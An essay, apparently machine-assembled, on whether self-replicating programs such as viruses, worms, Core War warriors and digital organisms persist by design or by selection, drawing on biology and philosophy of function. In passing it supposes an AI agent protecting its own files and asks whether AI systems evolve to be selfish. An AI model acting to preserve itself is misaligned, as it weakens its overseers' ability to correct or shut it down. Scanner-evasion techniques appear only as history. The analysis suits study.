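# Designed and selected persistence in self-replicating code

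## Self-replicating programs and what it means for them to persist

Self-replicating code is any program that makes a computer copy it. Computer viruses and worms are the familiar kinds. Players of the programming game Core War have written others to compete in the game, and researchers have built some, called digital organisms, to watch evolution inside a computer. Many of these programs are hard to remove, and a few have kept running for years after their authors abandoned them.

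Features that help a self-replicating program persist may have been designed by a programmer, so they don't by themselves show that the program is trying to survive. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) classes some viruses as "stealth" viruses. When an antivirus scanner requests data from the part of a disk where one of these sits, the virus intercepts the request and returns what a clean disk would have held, so the scanner finds nothing. A bacterium that survives a course of antibiotics by making an enzyme that breaks the drug down also has a feature that defeats a threat to it. But a programmer who knew about scanners wrote the virus's trick, whereas nobody designed the bacterium's resistance, which became common because the drug killed the bacteria without it.

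### How these programs copy themselves, and what removes them

A virus is code that adds itself to another program and cannot run until someone runs that host. In Spafford's day a typical virus was 200 to 4,000 bytes long. When a user starts an infected program, the virus usually runs first, copies itself into one or more other programs, and then hands control back to the host, so that the user notices nothing. The simplest viruses act only then. The more successful ones on early PCs stayed in memory until the machine restarted, infecting other programs as the user opened them. Shared disks and downloads carried the copies to new machines.

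Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues explain in *Fighting Computer Viruses*, an account of work at IBM in the 1990s, that antivirus software recognises a virus by a short signature, typically 16 to 30 bytes of the virus's several thousand. It then either erases the infected file or cuts out the viral code and rebuilds the original. Viruses also disappear when nobody is trying to remove them. Reports of file-infecting viruses fell steeply after 1992, which Kephart and colleagues attribute to Windows 3.1, because it crashed readily when such a virus was present. Users wiped their disks and reinstalled everything, often without knowing they had a virus.

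Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, defines a worm as a program that runs independently, without a host program, and can send a fully working version of itself to other machines. The first programs called worms were benign. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe software at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto that spread a computation over idle office computers at night. Each machine ran one segment of the worm, and the segments exchanged messages. If one stopped responding, the others treated it as lost, found another idle machine and loaded a copy there. One night a small test worm malfunctioned, perhaps because a copy had become corrupted, and by morning it had crashed dozens of machines and was still trying to spread to more. Shoch and Hupp stopped it with an emergency measure they had built in, a network message that told every segment to halt, but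 100 machines around the building were left out of action.

The Internet Worm of November 1988 had no such switch that its victims could use. It broke into thousands of computers through flaws in standard software. Programmers at Berkeley published interim steps against it within 12 hours of its discovery, and patches for the flaws followed that evening. Many sites had meanwhile disconnected from the network as a quarantine, so the fixes took longer to reach them.

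In Core War, which the columnist A. K. Dewdney introduced to readers of *Scientific American* in 1984, the copying happens inside a simulated computer. Two programs, known as warriors, sit in a circular stretch of memory and take turns to execute one instruction each. A warrior loses when it has no instruction left that the simulator can execute, usually because its opponent has overwritten its code. Some warriors stay in place and overwrite memory with useless data, while others copy themselves. The smallest, Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself to the next address, where the simulator then executes it, and so on around the memory.

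Digital organisms also inhabit a simulated computer, but no player is trying to win. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the biologist Thomas Ray treats processor time as their energy and memory as their material, and has them compete for both. Ray (1995) describes the hand-written ancestor of the organisms in his system, Tierra. Its 80 instructions request a block of memory, copy themselves into it, release the copy as a separate organism and repeat the process endlessly. Random errors alter some of the copies. A routine called the reaper clears space by removing the oldest organisms or those that have made the most errors. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper, the creatures would never die and there would be no room for new ones.

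Around 1990, computer viruses and Core War entered the debate over artificial life, the attempt to build or model living systems in other media. Spafford (1990) asked in the subtitle of *Computer Viruses* whether viruses were a form of artificial life. Steen Rasmussen, at Los Alamos, was experimenting with a "soup" of machine instructions in a memory modelled on Core War's. The reasons some of these programs last have little to do with whether they count as alive.

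### Copies, lineages and leftovers

"Persistence" can mean that a particular running copy resists removal, as with Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that Conficker switched off Windows updates, several security services and popular antivirus products on the machines it infected, and blocked access to security websites. Defenders cut the worm off from its controllers in 2009, and the controllers gave up on it. Its defences made removal harder, but they don't fully explain why nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. For years, hardly anyone tried to remove it. Cleanup seemed to be going more slowly than the replacement of old Windows XP computers, and Asghari and colleagues suspect that some internet providers no longer thought the worm enough of a threat to bother their customers about.

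Persistence can also apply to a lineage, a chain of copies linked by descent, which can outlast every copy in it. *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*, by Dewdney, describes the winner of the first international Core War tournament, an eight-instruction program that did little except place new copies of itself about 833 addresses further on, with no limit on how many. The opponent's bombs destroyed some copies, and others shut themselves down. Each copy repeatedly checked whether an enemy had overwritten its first line. If so, it ran into an instruction that could not execute and stopped, which kept it from running for the opponent. Individual copies therefore did something close to the opposite of protecting themselves, and the lineage survived because it produced new copies faster than it lost them.

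Mozi is a worm that infects routers, video recorders and other connected devices. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update meant to destroy it. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, found about 12,500 infected devices on an average day in 2025, not far below the counts from before the takedown, even though the median infection lasted only 10.4 hours and the mean about 49.

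The arithmetic behind this comes from epidemiology. Let *b* be the rate at which one infected machine infects others and *d* the rate at which infections end. An infection then lasts 1/*d* on average and leaves *b*/*d* successors. If that ratio stays below 1, the lineage dies out, however long individual copies last. If it is 1, the population holds steady, which for Mozi requires each infected device to infect only about one other every two days. Kephart and colleagues warn that the simplest version of this model fits real viruses badly. It predicts that a virus will either vanish or infect nearly everything, but many viruses stayed at a low, steady level for years, partly because people exchange software mostly within small groups. Mozi's copies also differ widely in how long they last, and a few long-lived ones help hold together a lineage of short-lived ones. Mohammed and colleagues found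 83 infected devices that stayed active throughout their measurements, and 71 percent of the others had listed at least one of these as a contact.

Some software lasts without copying or defending itself, simply because nobody deletes it. The American brokerage Knight Capital had a function called Power Peg in the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a summary of findings by the US securities regulator, reports that the firm stopped using the function in 2003 but neither deleted nor deactivated it. On August 1, 2012, after a faulty installation of new code, incoming orders triggered it. The SEC found that in 45 minutes the system sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212, and that the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. By then, Power Peg had lasted longer than most viruses of its generation,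 though nobody would say it had a will to live, so a program's age is weak evidence of such a will by itself.

### What natural selection requires

The bacterium's resistance needed no author because natural selection produced it. The standard short statement of what that takes comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
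2. Differences in survival and reproduction: in a given environment, some variants leave more descendants than others.
3. Heredity: parents that leave many descendants tend to have offspring that do so too.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls Lewontin's summary of those conditions perhaps the most commonly cited, and offers two reformulations. The summary is appealing because it is general. Lewontin points out that it specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so genes are optional, and that it doesn't require scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth are under selection if one divides faster.

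His simplest example is a molecule. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put strands of RNA in a test tube with the raw materials for more RNA and an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and one of the resulting mutants resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. If the two start in equal amounts, after 41 minutes the original has doubled 10 times and the mutant 20.5 times, so the mutant outnumbers the original by about 1,450 to 1. Without the chemical, both double every minute and the mutant has no advantage. The resistance works as a defence, even though the molecule has no goals and nobody designed it to resist anything.

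These conditions don't separate the bacterium from the computer virus, because computer viruses also meet all three, at least roughly, even though people wrote the variants. Computer viruses vary, and Spafford counted over a dozen variants of some of them. They differ in success. Only about 5 percent of known viruses ever turned up on the several hundred thousand PCs that Kephart and colleagues monitored, and the ten most common caused two thirds of all incidents. Copies also inherit whatever made their parents successful. Lewontin's summary doesn't specify where variation comes from, which is what one most needs to know for software.

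### Designed, selected and filtered persistence

Designed persistence is persistence due to features that someone wrote in so that the program would last or spread. Its mark is foresight, and the Internet Worm has a good example. Its author, Robert Tappan Morris, had the worm ask each machine whether a copy was already there, and skip the machine if the answer was yes. According to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, he worried that administrators would set their machines to answer yes falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He was countering a defence that nobody had yet mounted. Selection cannot do that, because it works only on differences that have already affected who survives. (The rule was also a blunder. Machines caught the worm again and again until they slowed to a crawl, and people noticed.)

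A program can be designed to spread without anyone caring whether it survives. Dewdney, in *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, passes on a story about a guessing game called Animal, whose programmer made it copy itself into other users' directories so that everyone would have the same version. The copies filled the company's disks. To get rid of them, someone released a new version that copied itself twice each time it was played, overwrote the old ones, and after a year displayed a goodbye message and deleted itself.

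Selected persistence comes from features that arose without foresight and accumulated because copies with them left more copies. The resistant RNA persists in this way. A digital organism can too, if the feature that keeps its lineage going came from a copying error rather than from a programmer.

Filtered design is the mixed case, in which people write the variants and the environment determines which of them last. Chip Wendell wrote MICE, but a tournament among 31 entries showed that fast breeding beat the alternatives entered. Virus writers who alter an existing virus until scanners miss it supply variants in much the same way, and the scanners filter them. Spafford concluded that programmers were the only source of change in viruses, which is compatible with a good deal of selection among the variants they write.

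Designed and selected persistence support different conclusions about whether software has a survival drive, meaning a standing disposition to protect its own continuation across many situations. A stealth routine is evidence of what its author wanted and which threats the author had thought of. It may be useless against other threats, as hiding from scanners was for file viruses once Windows 3.1 arrived, and another author can leave it out. A selected feature is evidence about past environments, and it too may be narrow, like resistance to a single chemical. But it can arise without anyone wanting it, so it can be expected to recur wherever copying, variation and the same pressure occur together, even in systems whose builders don't want it. If an AI agent protects its own files, that behaviour may have been designed or selected, or it may have come from training.

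Filtered design, in which an author creates a feature and the environment makes it common, is the hardest case to interpret. A widespread stealth routine runs the same way whether its author designed it to evade scanners or wrote something that did so by accident. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about the routine's history.

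## How to tell written-in persistence from selected persistence

Four questions help to recover the history of a feature that makes a program last:

1. Who or what produced the variants?
2. What decided which variants lasted?
3. Did the feature build up over many rounds?
4. Would it decay if the pressure stopped?

The best evidence of who produced a variant is a statement from its author or source code with the author's comments, but investigators seldom have either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), points out that translating source code into machine instructions removes the comments and leaves code that is almost impossible to decipher. Investigators who have only the finished program can still compare it with earlier versions. If a long routine appears complete in one version, with no partial forerunner, a programmer probably wrote it or took it from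 elsewhere, because copying errors usually change only a little code at a time.

To find out whether a feature determined which variants lasted, one has to compare copies that have it with copies that don't. Age alone isn't enough evidence, since a program can last merely because nobody deletes it, as Knight Capital's Power Peg did. A feature can also become common because it is part of a program that spreads for other reasons. If a fast-spreading virus happens to display a joke, the joke spreads too, even though it doesn't help the copies survive or spread.

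A single round of filtering can make an existing feature common, but assembling a complicated feature without foresight takes many rounds, each building on the survivors of the last. Selection would therefore leave behind a series of working intermediate forms. Programmers also improve their work in stages, so such a series is weak evidence of selection unless we know where the changes came from.

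An experimenter can check whether a defence decays by removing the threat and letting the copying continue. Copying errors that can build a defence can also break it, and without the threat, nothing weeds out copies with a broken defence. A hand-written defence in a program that copies itself exactly stays intact whether or not the threat remains. An evolved defence would also stay intact if copying became exact, so the test works only while copying errors continue.

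### A virus with a hidden version

Suppose a virus has 1,000 copies, and 100 of them contain a routine that hides them from a scanner. The other 900 infect new machines about as fast as the scanner cleans old ones, so their number holds steady, while the hidden copies grow by half each month. After six months there are 100 × 1.5⁶, or about 1,139, hidden copies out of a total of 2,039, so their share has risen from 10 percent to 56 percent.

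The hidden version's share depends only on the ratio of hidden to visible copies, which starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.5 each month. This ratio would grow just as fast if the number of hidden copies held steady and the number of visible ones fell by a third each month. After six months the hidden version would again make up 56 percent of the population, but the total would be down to 179 copies, so selection can strongly favour a feature even while the population is shrinking.

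Most copies in this example now hide because the scanner removed those that didn't, so selection explains how hiding spread. But the programmer wrote the hiding routine, and no amount of scanning would have produced it. The routine is byte for byte the same in month six as it was at the start. Since no changes accumulated, this is a case of filtered design.

Now suppose everyone switches off the scanner after month six. If the two versions then spread equally well, the hidden share stays at 56 percent indefinitely. If hiding is a disadvantage, and the ratio of hidden to visible copies falls by 10 percent a month, the hidden share drops to about 26 percent after a year. Either way, each surviving hidden copy hides as well as before.

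A hidden virus couldn't keep growing by 50 percent a month, partly because people who write scanners notice it once it becomes common. Its advantage would then depend on how common it was, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) reports an argument by Joshua Christie and colleagues that such complications are widespread in nature, so simple explanations of what a trait was selected for cover only the less interesting cases. Samir Okasha replied that the problem is milder if populations usually settle into a stable balance.

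The explanation changes if copying errors supply the variants. If nobody writes the hiding routine, and it requires three separate changes to the code that each occur by accident in one new copy out of 10,000, all three would occur together in one copy out of a trillion. A population that stays at about 1,000 and makes 1,000 new copies a month would take about 83 million years to make that many.

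If each change helps a little by itself, the wait is far shorter. The first change appears after about 10 months. With the same monthly factor of 1.5, it takes another 17 months to spread from one copy in 1,000 to half the population, and by then the next change can occur in many copies. Three rounds take about seven years. Some new variants would die out by chance while still rare, which might double the time, but the total would still be far less than 83 million years. Here selection explains why the routine exists as well as why it is common, because without the earlier rounds almost no copies would have had the changes that the last error added to.

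Philosophers have long disagreed about whether natural selection creates features or only filters them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the creative view with Karen Neander and the filter view with Elliott Sober. The filter view exactly describes how selection acts on the ready-made routine. Once gains accumulate, Neander's view seems better, because filtering in one round changes which variants copying errors can produce in the next.

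Selection can build a feature step by step only if every step is useful. If a feature needs three changes and the first two do nothing until the third arrives, selection won't spread those two, whereas a programmer could write all three at once, expecting them to work together. A feature that is useless until complete is therefore a sign of design, but not proof, because its parts may have done something else first. Feathers, for example, may have spread because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and only later become useful for flight. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba named such changes of use "exaptation".

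### What it means for a feature to have a function

Saying that a routine is *for* hiding, and doesn't merely happen to hide, makes a claim about its history. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright held that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there (Godfrey-Smith, 1993, *Functions*). This definition covers both designed and selected things. The standard examples in *Function and Teleology* are windscreen wipers, which are on the car because they clear water, and hearts, which exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. The definition also excludes lucky accidents, such as a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses.

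But Wright's formula counts too many things as functions. Christopher Boorse objected with examples such as a small rock that stays in place in a fast stream only because a larger rock rests on it. Holding up the larger rock explains why the small one is still there, so by Wright's formula that is its function. Ruth Millikan's account avoids this by requiring a lineage. A thing has a function if earlier members of its line did something that explains, through a process of selection, why the present members exist. Neander's definition, which Buller quotes, is narrower because it applies only to parts of organisms. A part's function is whatever similar parts did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Philosophers call such accounts selected-effects theories.

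On Millikan's account, the routine in the first copy of the hidden virus is for hiding only in the sense that its author meant it to hide. By month six, the current copies exist partly because their ancestors escaped the scanner, so the routine has acquired a selected function in addition to its designed one, even though its bytes have not changed.

Godfrey-Smith adds a distinction between what first established a trait and what has maintained it recently, and ties the trait's function to recent selection. This distinction is important for software because a routine can be designed at first and later maintained by selection. For example, a programmer may write a routine to defeat one scanner, and it may keep spreading because it also defeats a newer scanner that the programmer never saw.

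Most selected-effects theories apply only to things that reproduce. Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops that requirement, so a thing can acquire a function by being kept in preference to its rivals. His main example is the synapse, the junction at which one brain cell signals to another. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most of the cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye, because the synapses serving that eye displace the others. Disuse alone can't explain this, since a kitten with both eyes covered keeps cells that respond to both. The surviving synapses were kept because of what they did, even though none of them reproduced.

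Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks hardness is a function of rocks. Garson answers this objection by saying that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances, and that one rock's survival makes no difference to the next rock's. Neander then suggested piling the rocks up so that the hard ones grind down the soft. Garson admits this case is much trickier, and looks for an answer in a stricter definition of a population. The requirement still helps to classify software. Two programs competing for the last space on a disk meet it, while Power Peg, with no rivals, does not. The requirement also matters for any system that changes by keeping some of its parts and discarding others, which may include an AI model in training.

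Philip Kitcher instead tried to unite the designed and selected cases under a single notion of design, with human intention and natural selection as its two sources. For Kitcher, a part can have a function even if it was neither intended nor selected for that role, so long as it helps a designed whole meet some demand. In his example, a screw falls into a machine and makes a connection that the designer had overlooked. The machine works only because of the screw, and Kitcher says that making the connection is the screw's function.

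Godfrey-Smith thinks Kitcher's view is too quick to count lucky benefits as functions. Fruit flies that develop in the heat end up small, as an unavoidable effect of their chemistry, and flies in dry places do better if they are large. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cool ones dry, so the flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are the dry ones, so the same chemistry makes flies small where they would do better large. On Kitcher's view, the chemistry of the lucky flies would have the function of adjusting their size to the climate, even though it was never selected for that. A bug that accidentally helps a virus past a scanner is in the same position as the screw. By Wright's standard, the bug has no function at first, though it may gain one once copies with the bug have spread because of it.

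A much earlier attempt to unify the two started from selection instead. Around 1900 the French philosopher Edmond Goblot argued that natural selection and intelligent planning are both ways of choosing among possibilities. Natural selection works by trying them all out, while a planner compares them in thought and so finds a solution faster. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, credits Goblot with an early selected-effects theory but rejects his merging of selection and planning. The first spiral corkscrew, which Samuel Henshall invented in 1795, was for opening bottles before it had opened any. Henshall made it because he expected an advantage, whereas natural selection depends on an actual one. Garson makes the same objection to Kitcher's "design", which he says names two processes related only by analogy.

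For code, Garson's distinction matters most. Only a designed feature can exist because of an advantage it never had. Morris included the Internet Worm's one-in-seven rule because he expected it to help the worm, but it gave the worm away.

### Dennett's robot

If a programmer builds a machine that can keep itself going, its efforts to survive might still be only the programmer's efforts, carried out at a distance. Dennett tests that idea with a story about someone who wants to see the year 2401 and must spend four centuries asleep in a refrigerated chamber. The sleeper's descendants may not care enough to look after the chamber. A fixed installation with water and sunlight would be simpler, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a freeway there. So the sleeper puts the chamber inside a giant robot that can look for energy, notice danger and get out of the way.

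Other sleepers have had the same idea, and their robots compete for the same supplies. Some of these robots are cheaply built parasites. The robot has to judge which others to cooperate with. Because nobody can foresee four centuries of such encounters, it also has to set subsidiary goals for itself. Some of these goals may be bad for its own sleeper, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission.

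Dennett uses "client centrism" to mean the view that any purposes the robot has still belong to the sleeper, however far the robot strays. Human bodies came about as survival machines for genes, so our relation to our genes is like the robot's relation to the sleeper. Dennett thinks anyone who denies that the robot has purposes of its own should therefore deny that people do. He prefers to say that both the robot and people have their own purposes. In *Postscript, 1994*, he recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

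One weakness of the comparison is that genes, unlike the sleeper, don't want anything. Godfrey-Smith objects in general to describing evolution as a contest between agents with goals, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), an exchange of reviews and replies with Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues about one of his books. Someone who accepts that objection can say that the robot borrowed its purposes from a person, whereas people had nobody to borrow from. Dennett would answer that the ability to recognise and solve problems is what counts, and that the robot has it. So the argument doesn't prove that the robot has purposes, but it does show that "somebody built it" is a poor reason to deny them, unless one also explains why origins should matter more than abilities.

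The answer is easier for an ordinary virus. Dennett gives weight to the robot's capacity to redefine its goals, and says that everything simpler survival machines do, such as plants, can be explained by what they were made to preserve. A virus's stealth routine returns the same false answer to the same request every time, so by Dennett's standard the hiding is still the virus writer's project.

Self-replicating code or a machine can have a survival drive even if its persistence was designed. The robot's persistence is designed, but if the design worked, the robot would protect itself in many situations, including many its maker never imagined. That is a survival drive in the sense of a standing disposition. The drive would be instrumental, since the robot needs to last only to keep the sleeper alive. The stealth virus is unlikely to have a drive because it can do so little.

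### More and less Darwinian processes

In real cases, the four questions seldom all have clear answers. In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed treating "Darwinian" as a matter of degree and placing each population in a space with several dimensions. The review by Dennett and colleagues lists five of them: how faithfully offspring inherit traits, how much the population varies, how much its members compete to reproduce, how smooth the path to better forms is, and how much success depends on a member's own character rather than on luck or location.

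A low score on any of these hinders evolution in a different way. If inheritance is too unreliable, errors destroy improvements faster than the population can accumulate them. If success depends little on a member's own traits, the population drifts. If small changes rarely help, the population gets stuck with poor solutions. The cells of a human body descend from single-celled ancestors that competed freely, but whether a body cell's line continues now depends mostly on whether the cell is in the reproductive tissue. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of shift "de-Darwinizing".

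In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use the same framework to examine whether AI systems will evolve to be selfish. They count most computer viruses as marginal cases, because some reproduce more than others but nothing generates new variants as they spread. Inheritance has to be very accurate but not perfect. Animal and plant cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters of DNA copied in a generation, which is few enough for improvements to survive but still provides variation for selection to act on.

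Boudry and Friederich add dimensions that matter more for technology, including the size of the steps, whether features pass only from parent to offspring, and how far intelligent agents direct the process. On these, breeding and engineering lie in different places:

| | Bacteria under an antibiotic | Dog breeding | Aircraft engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Engineers' ideas, partly guided by physics |
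| What decides which last | The drug | Breeders' preferences | Tests, engineers and buyers |
| Usual size of steps | Small | Small | Small changes and wholesale redesigns |
| Route of inheritance | Parent to offspring, with some genes passing sideways | Parent to offspring | Copying within firms and borrowing between them |

Breeding differs from natural selection only in that people choose which animals reproduce, but that difference can reverse the result. Breeders have made many dogs meek by killing aggressive animals or refusing to breed from them. Boudry and Friederich conclude that guiding the selection has larger consequences than guiding the variation. That seems right for predicting what kind of creature will emerge, but finding out whether a programmer wrote a defence still requires tracing the variation to its source.

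The table also shows why a family tree can mislead. A virus writer can copy a routine from an unrelated virus. The routine then appears suddenly in the second virus, as a newly written one would, even if it developed over years elsewhere.

### The objection that design is also trial and error

Engineers build prototypes, watch them fail and change them. Even on paper, they reject most of their ideas before choosing one. A sceptic could say that design is just selection with some of the trials done on paper, as Goblot thought, and that a written defence differs from an evolved one only in degree.

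Much of this is true. Boudry and Friederich describe aircraft as the product partly of trial and error and partly of an understanding of aerodynamics, and the proportions can vary. But a difference of degree can be very large, and here we can roughly measure it by counting attempts. If a programmer gets past a new scanner on the third try, and random changes to the same virus would take a million tries, then the programmer found the solution almost entirely through knowledge.

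Design does not depend on trials either. Garson borrows William Wimsatt's argument that an all-knowing God could create things for a purpose without trying out alternatives, even in thought. Human designers do need trials, but unlike selection, they expect a thing to do something, and that expectation is enough to give it a purpose before the first trial.

The sceptic's case is strongest where the designer understands least. A virus writer might change code at random, run every version past a scanner, keep whatever gets through and repeat the process with those versions. The writer wants the virus to hide and designed the search, but selection produced the hiding, because the changes were random, the scanner determined which ones survived, and the gains accumulated over many rounds.

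## What released viruses and worms show

Early PC viruses did little except copy themselves, while some later ones could hide, resist analysis or change their appearance. Spafford sorts them into five "generations", each with features that made viruses harder to detect or remove.

| Generation | What was new | What it protected against |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Nothing beyond copying | Nothing |
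| Self-recognising | A marker in each infected file, which the virus looks for before infecting | Repeated infection, which made files swell and gave the virus away |
| Stealth | False answers to requests that would expose the virus | Scanners that read the disk |
| Armoured | Confusing, unnecessary code, and sometimes attacks on antivirus software | People analysing the virus, and antivirus programs |
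| Polymorphic | A different form in each new copy | Scanners that look for a fixed sequence of bytes |

Some of these defences created new weaknesses. A scanner could search for the marker that prevented repeated infection, and an antivirus program could put the same marker on a clean system to keep the virus out. Morris feared this kind of trick when he wrote the Internet Worm's one-in-seven rule. Armouring made a virus larger and therefore easier to notice. Spafford thought no virus yet written was complicated enough to delay a trained analyst for long.

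The generations of viruses are levels of sophistication and don't follow a strict historical order. Brain, which appeared in January 1986 and is generally considered the first significant MS-DOS virus, already had stealth features, while many viruses discovered in the early 1990s were still simple. A programmer could write stealth into the first version of a virus, but if copying errors and selection had produced it, simple viruses and partly working forms of stealth should have come first.

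Spafford likewise concludes that programmers added every feature of viruses that looks like self-protection or aggression, such as DenZuk's routine for finding and overwriting copies of Brain. He says they usually did so to make a virus harder to find. He considers the objection that outside causes also change organisms, as when background radiation causes mutations, and replies that organisms also change without any obvious outside agency. A better reply is that radiation causes both helpful and harmful mutations, while a programmer makes a change because he expects it to help.

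Copies of a polymorphic virus vary without anyone editing them. Some polymorphic viruses encrypt themselves with a new random key each time they infect a file, so a scanner that looks for a fixed pattern of bytes misses them. Spafford argues that this changes a virus's structure but not what it does, and that a person designed the way it varies.

This kind of variation also can't accumulate. Suppose a scanner recognises one form in a hundred. A copy with any of the other 99 forms survives, but its own copies get new random keys, so the scanner will recognise one in a hundred of those too. Survivors don't pass on the form that saved them, so the variation fails Lewontin's third condition, heredity. The copies do inherit the scrambling routine, but a programmer wrote it. Some virus writers also released such routines on bulletin boards as polymorphic "toolkits", which other programmers built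 into several viruses.

### Which viruses spread

Spafford's conclusion is about where the variants came from. How they fared afterwards depended heavily on the environment. Most viruses failed. Kephart and colleagues saw 5 percent of viruses on their customers' PCs, and many of those turned up only once. A successful virus typically spread for about a year and then levelled off.

Kephart and colleagues describe, under the heading "Evolution in Action", how changes in PCs favoured one kind of virus after another. File viruses made up about 85 percent of known viruses, but they faded once Windows 3.1 became popular. Boot viruses, which sit in the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts, made up about 5 percent, but they usually ran alongside Windows 3.1 without trouble and dominated from late 1992 to late 1995. Windows 95 then warned users about most changes to that part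 of the disk, and most boot viruses couldn't spread under it. Macro viruses, which travel inside documents, took over. The first one seen in circulation, Concept, infected its first Word document in late 1995 and soon became the most common virus in the world, because people exchange documents more often than programs.

"Evolution" here means a change in which kinds of virus are common. File viruses crashed Windows 3.1 and didn't adapt to it. Boot viruses that were already spreading before Windows 3.1 happened to suit it, which became important when the system changed, but their programmers couldn't have planned for this. The change filtered variants that people had written, and such filtering can favour a feature for reasons its programmer never considered.

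*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares 25 years of malicious software to ecological succession, the replacement of one community of species by another, as when shrubs and then trees take over an abandoned field. The paper attributes the changes to outside disturbances, competition between malicious programs, and the contest with antivirus software. The comparison suits the evidence from PCs because succession can happen without any of the species evolving.

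Filtering also seems to have favoured some families of code over others. In *On the Evolution of Malware Species*, Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou (2012) analysed the WildList, a regularly updated list of malicious programs that antivirus researchers have found on ordinary users' machines. The ten largest families accounted for 38 percent of the programs listed in July 1993 and 77 percent in January 2010. The researchers conclude that someone who wants a virus to spread is better off modifying a well-maintained family than starting from scratch. Their figures count versions rather than infected machines, so a family can rise up the list because its authors release many versions, even if each infects few computers.

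Malicious programs also affect one another's chances of persisting. *The Ecology of Malware*, by Crandall, Ensafi and colleagues, used two years of attacks on a decoy computer to work out which kinds of worm were present in 1,453 networks. It tested whether kinds that exploit similar machines appeared in the same network less often than chance would predict, and the initial results suggested competition. The method was crude, because it identified the kinds only by the network port that each attack used. But some competition certainly exists, because programmers wrote it into their worms. Welchia attacked the worm Blaster, and Dabber spread through a flaw in the code of the worm Sasser.

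Released viruses and worms differ in success, and sometimes compete. Boudry and Friederich call most of them marginal cases of evolution because they lack a source of new variants. This description fits most viruses of Spafford's day if the population includes only the copies that a virus makes of itself. If the population also includes the versions that people write, it has plenty of variation, though foresight guides much of it. Some viruses did change even in copies that no person edited.

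### Macro viruses that changed by accident

Copying errors rarely produce a new virus when the original is in machine language, the numerical instructions that a processor executes directly. Chess, in *Mushy Mutating Macros*, calls such viruses brittle because they are compact and depend on almost every byte, so an error usually leaves code that no longer spreads. One exception was Frodo, in which a bug occasionally corrupted the payload, the part of a virus that does something other than spread. The payload was supposed to overwrite a key part of the hard disk, but the damaged version only froze the computer, and the virus spread as well as before.

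Errors break macro viruses much less easily. A macro is a small program that automates tasks in an application such as Word, and a virus may consist of several. Errors can fall in comments, which don't affect what the code does, or in a macro that the virus doesn't need for copying. Bontchev adds in *Macro Virus Identification Problems* that many virus writers instructed Word to skip over errors, and that most macro viruses contained the copying code several times. He suspects that the writers repeated the code out of laziness. Pasting it into each macro was easier than writing one shared routine when they wanted a virus to spread whenever the user chose any of several menu commands.

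If Bontchev is right about that, the repetition helped viruses survive damage, although the people who wrote it didn't design it for that purpose. Macro viruses also weaken one of Spafford's reasons for doubting that viruses could evolve. He thought a virus programmed to evolve would probably be larger than the operating system it ran on, but macro viruses could change and still work while remaining small, partly because Word tolerated so many of their errors.

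Accidental changes became common. Chess counted more than 70 variants of a virus called NPAD and attributed virtually all of them to corruption. Roughly half of NPAD's 100 lines were payload that seldom ran, so an error there usually did not hinder its spread. The variants passed on their changes, but Chess gives no evidence that any spread better than the original.

Rapi changed in a more regular way. A bug kept it from copying some of its macros when a user saved a document with the ordinary Save command. According to Bontchev, the resulting version soon lost more macros, leaving a third version that could still copy itself and lost no more. The number of macros in an infected document had fallen from seven to three. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), a reprint of a 1999 article, calls this "devolving". A reduced set of macros that can still copy itself is a "viable devolved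 virus", while a set that can't copy itself dies out.

Copies of Rapi inherited its changes and any further damage. If an error altered the payload macro, which all three versions kept, the altered macro could appear in all three. The third version was the most stable, but that doesn't mean selection favoured it. Suppose that in each round of copying a fifth of the full versions lose macros for good, and that full and reduced versions spread equally well. After ten rounds, the full version makes up only about 11 percent of the population. The reduced version takes over because copying errors remove macros and never restore them, even though it has no advantage in survival or reproduction.

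Antivirus programs sometimes altered a virus called DZT by accident. DZT had two macros, and either could spread without the other. Suppose DZT infected a machine that already had Concept and overwrote one of Concept's macros with its own macro of the same name. An antivirus program that recognised only Concept would delete macros by name, removing one of DZT's macros and leaving the other to spread as a new virus. Bontchev found that many scanners on the market would do this. Again, later copies inherited the change. Chess points out that if scanners recognised only one of DZT's macros, a copy that had lost that macro would escape them and spread more successfully than the original. Selection would then favour an accidental change, but Chess presents this as a possibility, not something he observed.

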